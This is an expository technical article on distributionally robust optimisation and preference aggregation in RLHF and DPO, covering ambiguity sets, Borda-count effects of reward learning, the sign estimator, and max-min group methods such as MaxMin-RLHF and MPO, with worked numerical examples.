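# Distributionally robust optimisation for preference learning and AI alignment

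## Background: learning from preferences and optimising for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. Ordinary statistical training selects the model with the lowest average error on a dataset, assuming that future cases will resemble it. DRO considers many plausible data distributions and selects the model with the lowest worst-case average error across them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Machine-learning researchers have recently applied DRO to preference learning, which trains AI systems on people's choices between alternatives.

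Preference learning is a standard tool of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers of a language model show people several responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. They usually pool the answers, which assumes that everyone shares one standard of quality and that future users will resemble the people asked. Both assumptions can fail. A model can please the average annotator while serving a tenth of its users badly, or do well until its users change. Worst-case training gives some protection against these failures, but only for the populations that developers include in the problem, and only as measured by the loss they choose.

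### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In a game, the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. Programs trained on a poor formula tend to learn behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead infers the reward from people's judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. People find it much easier to compare attempts at a task than to demonstrate it, and they need not be good at the task to judge it.

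Most later work on preference learning for language models starts from the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

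Some notation helps from here on. A language model is a *policy*, $\pi(y \mid x)$: a rule giving each possible response $y$ a probability for each prompt $x$. The model as it stood before preference training is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The link between rewards and choices is usually the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

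$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give an even chance. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average surprise at the choices people actually made, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

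This formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons don't determine the zero point of anyone's reward. This is harmless when training a single policy, but it makes it harder to compare how well off two groups are, since neither group's choices determine its zero point.

The reinforcement-learning step then maximises

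$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The first term is an average of rewards, which limits the goals it can express. General-utility reinforcement learning allows any function of the policy's occupancy measure (how often it gives each response to each prompt), so it can express goals that no average of rewards can.

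Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

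$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the *margin*, the scaled difference between how far the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response and of the rejected one:

$$m = \beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

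Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ by ordinary gradient descent. Each comparison's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, so the comparisons that the policy currently orders wrongly get the most weight. Standard DPO and RLHF both minimise an average over one pooled dataset.

### The people inside the average

The InstructGPT paper reports that its labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. For most comparisons, OpenAI collected a label from only one contractor to save money, so the data can't show where other contractors would have disagreed. The researchers did split the labellers into five groups and test reward models on the group left out of training. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on labellers used in training to 69.6% on those left out. This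 suggests that the reward models generalise to similar contractors, but it gives little evidence about how well they predict other people's preferences.

Suppose 70% of annotators choose response A over response B nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose A only two times in ten. When their comparisons are pooled, A wins 69% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts its reward about 0.8 above B's. This matches neither group, since the difference is about 2.2 for the majority and about −1.4 for the minority. If the proportions are swapped, A wins only 41% of the time and the ranking reverses, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

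This is one kind of *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that holds in use. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) write the probability of a labelled comparison as the product of the chance of the prompt, the chance that the data-collecting model wrote each of the two responses, and the chance that an annotator prefers one to the other. Each of these can shift. Users may start asking about different things, the trained policy may write responses unlike any in the data, and preferences may differ by region or drift over time. The chance of a preference is an average over annotators, so it also changes when the mix of people changes, even if every individual stays the same.

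User populations change over time. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users with names classifiable as masculine or feminine, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. These figures give some sense of how large such shifts can be, though they don't show whether the two groups differ much in their preferences over responses.

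Outside constructed examples, these shifts tend to occur together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference datasets they were not trained on, and notes that each switch of dataset changes the prompts, the style of the responses and the labelling rules at once. A drop in accuracy therefore can't be traced to a single cause.

Reweighting the choices in a dataset to represent a different population cannot recover a preference that nobody had the chance to express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had curated to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models of the time matched only 41% of these preferences and clustered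 towards secular and self-expressive values. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model, as data collectors commonly do, on average only 15% of the sets contained any response that leaned towards traditional values. Annotators given the other sets would have no way to show that they wanted such a response.

### Minimising a maximum

DRO replaces the single average with the largest of many. For a model with parameters $\theta$, a loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ on each data point $z$, and a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, it solves

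$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

In the work of Xu and colleagues, $z$ is a labelled comparison and $\ell$ is the DPO loss. The inner maximum is the highest average loss a given model can have under any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, and training looks for the model that minimises this loss. The order of the minimum and maximum matters because the same model faces every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ and cannot be adjusted once the distribution is chosen.

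$\mathcal{Q}$ is the *ambiguity set*. Kuhn and colleagues describe two older methods as the extremes of DRO. If the set contains a single distribution, DRO is ordinary training on the average loss. If it contains every distribution over the possible data points, DRO optimises for the single worst point. This is classical robust optimisation, which they describe as often too conservative for practical use.

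Ignoring sampling error, the future average loss cannot exceed the maximum that training has minimised if the future distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$. This guarantee does not cover distributions outside $\mathcal{Q}$, and the maximum may still be high.

### The common ambiguity sets

The easiest set to interpret consists of mixtures of named groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the training data as a mixture of groups and allow any non-negative weights that sum to one. Average loss is linear in those weights, so the worst mixture puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same approach to DPO, with an algorithm that shifts weight towards groups as their losses accumulate. This requires defining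 the groups in advance and recording which group each comparison came from.

Without group labels, the usual choice is a ball around the observed data $\hat{P}$, which contains every distribution $Q$ whose distance from $\hat{P}$ is at most some *radius*. Researchers measure this distance in several ways.

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence, familiar from the RLHF penalty, is the average of $\log(Q/\hat{P})$ under $Q$.
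- The chi-squared divergence is the average of $(Q/\hat{P} - 1)^2$ under $\hat{P}$. Because of the square, inflating a few data points heavily costs far more than inflating many of them slightly.
- Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that $Q$ and $\hat{P}$ give to any event, and runs from 0 to 1.
- The Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as piles of sand. In its simplest form it is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work means the amount of sand times the distance it travels.

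These choices differ in the kind of change they allow. A Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared ball around a dataset contains only reweightings of the comparisons already in it, so a prompt that never occurred keeps probability zero at any radius. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that Kullback–Leibler balls around a finite sample therefore typically exclude the true distribution. A Wasserstein ball allows unseen data points that lie near observed ones, but there is no obvious way to define how near two pieces of text are. A total variation ball can be defined with or without unseen data points, though most authors restrict it to reweightings.

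### What the radius decides

Suppose one group of annotators supplies 90% of the comparisons and another supplies 10%, and a policy has a loss of 0.2 on every comparison from the majority and 1.0 on every comparison from the minority. In DPO terms, a loss of 0.2 means that the policy implies an 82% chance of the choice the annotator made. A loss of 1.0 means a 37% chance, which is worse than random guessing (50%, or a loss of 0.69). The average loss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28, well below the loss from random guessing.

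If the shares can move by up to 0.1, the worst case is an 80/20 split, with a loss of 0.36. If they can take any values, the worst case is a population made up entirely of the minority, with a loss of 1.0. For each split, the table gives the radius of the smallest ball that contains it under three of the distances.

| Majority / minority | Average loss | Total variation | Chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler |
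|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 1.78 | 0.51 |
| 0 / 100 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.30 |

Now suppose training could also produce a second policy, with losses of 0.5 on the majority and 0.6 on the minority. At the original 90/10 split, the first policy has the lower average loss, 0.28 against 0.51. If the shares may move by 0.1, it also has the lower worst-case loss, 0.36 against 0.52. The second policy has the lower worst case only when the set includes populations in which the minority exceeds about 43%. If the shares can take any values, its worst case is 0.6, against 1.0 for the first policy. But if the population then stays at 90/10, the second policy's average loss is nearly twice the first's.

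Choosing the radius therefore means deciding how far a future population can differ from today's and still deserve protection, and how much today's average user should give up for that protection. With a small radius, even a method labelled "robust" can lead to the same decision as ordinary training.

Statistical theory gives some help in choosing the radius, mostly when the only worry is that a finite sample misrepresents a fixed population. In that case the radius can shrink as data accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues note that DRO then turns back into ordinary training. But there is no reason to shrink a radius meant to cover a change of population, because more comparisons from the same annotators don't measure how far future users will differ from them.

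*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows how to base the radius on the size of the minority groups to be protected, even when the data has no group labels. It proves that the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball of radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ bounds the average loss of any minority group whose share is at least $\alpha$. For a 10% group, that radius is 81. This approach is attractive because the developer needs only a lower limit on the size of the groups worth protecting.

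The drawback of a general ball is pessimism. As the table shows, a radius of 9 is enough to include a population made up only of the 10% group, but it also includes one made up of the worst-predicted tenth of all comparisons, whoever made them. A radius of 81 includes a population made up of the worst-predicted 1.2%. Those comparisons may have nothing in common except a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues prefer named groups because general balls can produce models that guard against implausible populations.

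A high loss can also come from error. Robustness to label noise, to new prompts and to under-represented people are three different aims, and a method for one can work against another. Worst-case training gives extra weight to comparisons that the model predicts badly, which is right if they came from a neglected group but wrong if a tired annotator clicked the wrong button. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many classical estimators for data with outliers do the reverse, optimising for the *best* distribution in the set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists label noise, genuine ambiguity of preference and distribution shift as separate problems, but they cannot be told apart from a single comparison. Dismissing disagreement as noise is risky, since *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that differences between annotators often have structure.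 The same paper suggests that one person's labels may shift systematically with working conditions. If so, even perfect records of who made each comparison would not fully separate error from preference.

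## Formal results on what a single averaged reward loses

Pooling comparisons averages people's choices, and this can rank two responses differently from an average of their rewards. Suppose 80% of people have a reward gap of +1 between response A and response B, a mild preference for A, and the other 20% have a gap of −5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second group 0.7% of the time, so the pooled choice rate for A is

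$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.007 \approx 0.586.$$

For a single pair with pooled rate $p$, training minimises $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$ over the model's predicted rate $q$. The minimum is at $q=p$, so with $p=0.586$ the fitted gap is $\log(0.586/0.414)\approx +0.35$. But the mean gap across people is $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 5=-0.2$. The reward model therefore ranks A above B even though B has the higher average reward, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

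This happens because the logistic function is nearly flat at large negative gaps. A gap of −5 already gives a choice rate near zero, so a gap of −50 would produce almost the same data. The fitted gap therefore stays above +0.34 however strongly the minority dislikes A, while the mean gap can fall without limit.

Policy training can magnify the error. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, a policy trained on the fitted gap produces A 97% of the time, whereas one trained on the mean gap would produce it 12% of the time.

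### How far the pooled reward lies from each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to bound the damage to a particular group. Group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the population and has choice probabilities $p_u$. They measure the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between the groups' choice probabilities. For a single comparison, this is the difference between the two groups' rates of choosing A, which is 0.72 in the example above.

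They also assume that rewards are linear, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the response and $\phi$ holds the weights that training learns. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights fitted to the pooled data, $\phi_u^*$ the weights fitted to group $u$ alone, and $D$ an upper limit on the length of $\psi$. Their Lemma 1 is

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},\qquad \epsilon=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\ne u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j).$$

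Here $j$ is some other group, and $\epsilon$ is how much further $u$ is from $j$ than any other group is. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. The guaranteed mismatch is larger for a group that is small or unusual.

In the example, with a single feature equal to ½ for A and −½ for B, the lemma guarantees a mismatch of at least 0.29 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority. The actual mismatches are 5.35 and 0.65, so the bound holds but is very loose.

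The lemma also requires $\epsilon$ to be positive. If an analyst records the minority as two groups with identical preferences, both are equally far from the majority, so no choice of $j$ gives either group a positive $\epsilon$. The lemma then guarantees nothing, even though the pooled reward serves these people just as badly as before. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a single linear reward that can reproduce the pooled choice rates exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge a bug in an earlier proof, but the published one, which uses the triangle inequality, is sound under these assumptions.

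Theorem 1 carries the result over to policies. The *alignment gap* for group $u$ is a regret: the value of the group's own best policy minus the value of the policy trained on the pooled reward, where value means the group's expected reward less the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues give the bound

$$\text{Align-Gap}\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\eta(u))\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2 L_\pi\,\beta^2}.$$

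Here $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^\top\Psi$, a matrix built from the responses' features, and is zero if some features are redundant. The constant $L_\pi$ equals $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that the policies give to any response. Any particular paragraph is extremely unlikely under a language model, so $c$ is tiny and the guaranteed gap is close to zero in practice.

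The published proof also contains a mistake in its last step, which inserts Lemma 1 into a squared norm without squaring $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. This makes the stated bound too strong. A counterexample has two equally large groups with reward gaps of 0 and 0.01, the same single feature, an even reference policy and $\beta=1$. The first group's true alignment gap is about 0.000003, but the stated lower bound is about 0.00002.

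The qualitative conclusion survives, because there is an exact expression for the gap. Substituting Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy into the penalised objective gives

$$\text{Align-Gap}=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_u^*\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the policy trained on the pooled reward and $\pi_u^*$ is the group's own best policy. The gap is positive whenever these two policies differ. In the 80/20 example with $\beta=1$ and an even reference policy, it is 2.26 for the minority and 0.05 for the majority.

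Theorem 1, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, shows only that no single policy can be the best one for two groups whose best policies differ. The policy they recommend, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group, also has a positive alignment gap for at least one of the two groups, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one compromise to another.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

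With three or more responses, a single reward usually can't reproduce all the pooled choice rates. Suppose half of the population is indifferent between A, B and C, and the other half has a reward gap of 2 between A and B and another gap of 2 between B and C. The pooled rates imply a gap of 0.80 for each of these two pairs, so a consistent reward would need a gap of 1.60 between A and C. But the pooled rate for A against C implies a gap of only 1.05, so training has to compromise between the three rates.

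Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a single reward model compromises between conflicting judgements. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but that the model cannot observe, such as who the annotator is, a lapse of attention, or which of two instructions the annotator was following. If comparisons are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give each response any score, then the learned reward ranks responses by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which here is a response's average probability of being preferred to another response.

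Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn competitor. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

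This ranking can differ from head-to-head majorities. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A wins 53% of the time on average against the other two responses, and B wins 72%, so B gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers A to each alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair.

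B ranks above A only because C is sampled often enough. If data collectors sampled C less than about 2.4% of the time, A would come first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that DPO has the same weakness, with an example in which raising a third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Unlimited data covering every response would not remove the effect. It also appears in survey data. When people were asked whether they would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, the Borda ranking of the answers differed from the ranking by average reward and changed with the sampling. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates can change the learned rewards even if nobody's preferences have changed.

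The Borda count also discards much of the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when each person's choices follow their utilities without error, it amounts to averaging a response's percentile in each person's own ranking rather than its utility to them. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Each user's vote counts the same, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

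Whether this is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, at the risk of favouring bland ones. Another known weakness of the Borda count is that it rewards strategic voting. An annotator who wants A to win and prefers B to C can still vote for C over B to lower the score of B, A's main rival.

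The theorem applies to an idealised reward model, whereas real ones score all responses with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report that, with this restriction, a linear reward model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. The unrestricted Borda count never does this. For a trained network, the Borda count therefore indicates the likely ranking but does not guarantee it.

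### The sign estimator

In general, no change to the training loss can recover average utility from pooled comparisons. A population in which everyone has a gap of +0.35 chooses A 58.6% of the time, as does the 80/20 population, whose mean gap is −0.2. The two populations produce the same data even though their average gaps have opposite signs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result and propose reward models that output a distribution of utilities rather than one number. Recovering the average requires either a further assumption about people or further data.

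Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, add the assumption that, for any pair of responses, the gap between a person's rewards for the two is distributed symmetrically around its mean across people. The normal distributions that economists commonly use to model varied tastes satisfy this. Under symmetry, the pooled choice rate exceeds one half exactly when the mean gap is positive, so the majority always chooses the response with the higher mean reward.

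Standard reward learning can still go wrong here, because it fits the size of each majority as well as its direction. One of the paper's counterexamples has two features and two equally large groups, with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1), so the average weights are (1, 0). If the feature differences between responses are independent and normally distributed, the standard fit gives the second feature a positive weight, and the fitted weights point about 13 degrees away from the average however much data there is. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed features, the fit is an average of people's preferences weighted by the average variance of each person's choices, so people who choose decisively count for less.

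Their remedy is to fit only the direction of each choice. With $Y=1$ if the annotator prefers the first response and $Y=0$ otherwise, the sign estimator minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big)\big],$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two prompt–response pairs. A correctly ordered comparison contributes −1 and a wrongly ordered one +1, whatever the size of the gap. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent nothing to work with, so in practice the researchers replace it with a steep smooth curve that they sharpen during training.

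Under symmetry, the estimator recovers the ordering of responses by average utility. For linear rewards and suitably varied data, it also recovers the direction of the average weights. The error in that direction shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The estimator doesn't recover the scale of the rewards, but for linear rewards this matters little because rescaling them has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

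Aouad and colleagues measured the gain using 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated each persona's probability of preferring one response to another across 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a linear utility to each persona, treated these utilities as the truth, and drew artificial choices from them. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs that the learned reward ordered differently from the true average fell from 11.6% to 8.2%, a relative reduction of 29%, though the paper's text also gives a figure of 40%. The sign estimator also did better than Chakraborty and colleagues' method of sorting annotators into groups, which requires data on which comparisons came from the same person.

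This result is encouraging because the personas were not built to satisfy the symmetry assumption. But humans made none of the comparisons, and an error of 41 degrees is still large.

The estimator does not fix the 80/20 example. Most choices there favour A, so it ranks A first, as the standard fit does. Nor does it fix the two-group example that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The assumption excludes this kind of asymmetry, where a small minority has intense preferences.

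Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose instead to record how long people take to choose, as well as what they choose. They assume that a person weighs two options by accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. In the 80/20 example, the minority would decide more than twice as fast as the majority on average. They prove that choices and response times together identify the average utility gap without assuming symmetry, even with only one choice per person, provided that everyone has the same threshold. Their real-world test used choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, not comparisons of text. With long responses, much of the recorded time would be reading time, which the method would have to separate from decision time.

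### Which aggregate to aim for

Much of this criticism treats average utility as the right target. Aouad and colleagues defend that target with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of individual utilities from axioms about rational choice under risk and equal treatment of individuals. Applying the theorem here requires utilities that are comparable between people, but the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. Someone who always picks the response without a typo has a large reward gap but may hardly care. In the 80/20 example, the minority's gap of −5 means they choose B 99.3% of the time. Comparisons alone can't show whether B matters five times as much to each of them as A does to a member of the majority. If it doesn't, ranking A first may be the better decision.

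Even when utilities can be compared between people, maximising the average is not the only reasonable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a more egalitarian objective ranks the first higher. They also report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to optimise such an objective, because an indifferent population produces the same even split as one divided between strong opposing preferences. Two can be enough under some structural conditions.

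*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, leaves open whether the goal should be an average, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility or a robust aggregate. The theorems above show that pooled training can rank responses differently from average utility and can leave a minority far from its preferred policy, but they do not determine which goal to choose. Chakraborty and colleagues choose to protect the worst-off group on egalitarian grounds, and their bounds are equally compatible with other goals.

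## Worst-case training over named groups

A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can train for the worst-off group instead of the average. Two methods from 2024 do this. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, trains one policy for everybody and maximises the lowest group reward. Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, puts a group label in the prompt and minimises the largest group loss. The two are easy to confuse, and *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes both as optimising the worst-case group loss. The label matters a great deal because it lets a policy, in principle, give every group what it wants. When groups that want different responses have to share a policy without labels, improving it for one group often makes it worse for another.

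### One policy for everybody

MaxMin-RLHF starts by fitting a separate reward model $r_u$ to each group's comparisons, after clustering the annotators if nobody recorded their groups. It then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The training loop has four steps:

1. Estimate each group's average reward for the current policy's responses.
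2. Select the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, less the usual penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each step can move the policy.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose group 1 values response A at 1 and response B at 0, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 0.2. If we ignore the penalty, a policy that answers A with probability $p$ gives group 1 an average of $p$ and group 2 an average of $0.2(1-p)$. The loop lowers $p$ when it is above 1/6, because group 2 is then worse off, and raises it when it is below 1/6, because group 1 is. So $p$ hovers around 1/6, where each group gets about 0.17.

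If group 1 makes up 95% of users, always answering A would give a mean reward of 0.95. Compared with that, among 100 users, the max-min policy lowers the reward by about 0.83 for each of the 95 members of group 1 and raises it by about 0.17 for each of the five members of group 2. Group shares don't appear in the objective, so the policy would be the same if group 2 were one user in a million. This is a large loss for a small gain, though an egalitarian may accept it.

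Xiong and Singh study compromises between the average and the minimum, using objectives of the form $\big(\sum_u \alpha_u R_u^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$, where $R_u$ is group $u$'s expected reward minus the penalty and $\alpha_u$ is its weight. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the weighted average, and the limit as $\rho$ falls to $-\infty$ is the max-min objective. In the example, with weights equal to the population shares, an exponent close to 0 gives a policy that answers A about 95% of the time.

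A more basic difficulty is that comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's reward. If group 2's rewards were 1 and 1.2, it would make the same choices, but it would never be the worse-off group, and the max-min policy would always answer A. If they were −0.2 and 0, the policy would always answer B.

Any max-min result therefore depends on how the zero point of each group's reward is set, and that choice can matter as much as the choice between average and worst case. Xiong and Singh choose a baseline policy and assume that every reward has the same average under it. If the baseline answers A half the time, the max-min policy in the example is the baseline itself, because any change would lower one group's average reward below that shared value. Minimising the larger of the two groups' regrets instead would give A a probability of 5/6.

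Fitting a separate reward model to each group also works least well for the small, badly served groups that motivate the method. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that the smallest group gets the least accurate model. For linear rewards, the standard error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If the comparisons are otherwise similar, the bound for a group that supplies 5% of the data is about 4.4 times as large as the bound for one that supplies 95%. When Mukherjee and colleagues reran one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments with different shares, the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before the two groups came close to parity.

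Mukherjee and colleagues propose that groups share a small number of underlying traits and differ only in how much weight they give to each. Everyone's comparisons then help estimate the traits, and a group's own comparisons only have to determine its weights. This should help a minority whose tastes overlap with other people's, but it does little for one that cares about something nobody else does. When the groups share no traits, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

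### Mixing finished policies

MaxMin-RLHF is expensive because it runs reinforcement learning against several reward models. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid this by combining policies that developers have already trained. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization, takes one policy $\pi_k$ for each group or objective, trained by DPO or RLHF from the same reference policy with the same $\beta$. It multiplies their probabilities together:

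$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x,\lambda)}\prod_{k}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1.$$

The product form follows from a standard result in game theory. The penalised objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights on the groups' rewards, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped. The max-min policy is therefore also the best policy for some fixed weighted average of the rewards. By Rafailov and colleagues' formula, the best policy for a weighted average of rewards is the weighted product of the best policies for each reward. Finding the max-min policy then requires only finding one weight per policy, rather than training a whole network.

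The right weights minimise the average of $\log Z(x,\lambda)$ over prompts. Wang and colleagues start with equal weights, draw a prompt and a batch of responses from the reference policy, and estimate how $\log Z$ changes with each weight. They shrink the weights that raise it, enlarge the others, and rescale. Their error bound has one term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps and another inversely proportional to the batch size. Xiong and Singh use the same product rule to handle their wider family of objectives with almost no further training.

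Wang and colleagues normalise each reward before taking the minimum, so that a reward lower than the others for every response does not determine the policy on its own. They subtract $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$ from each reward. Each group's normalised reward, less the penalty, then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$, which is the group's alignment gap with its sign reversed. Mixing Preference Optimization therefore minimises the largest alignment gap, rather than maximising the lowest reward as MaxMin-RLHF does.

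The two objectives can lead to very different policies. In the A/B example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the two responses equal probability, MaxMin-RLHF's objective still leads to a policy that answers A 17% of the time. The normalised objective leads to one that answers A 82% of the time, because it takes into account that Group 1 has far more to lose from the wrong response. A developer who chooses the method that needs less compute therefore also adopts a different definition of the worst-off group.

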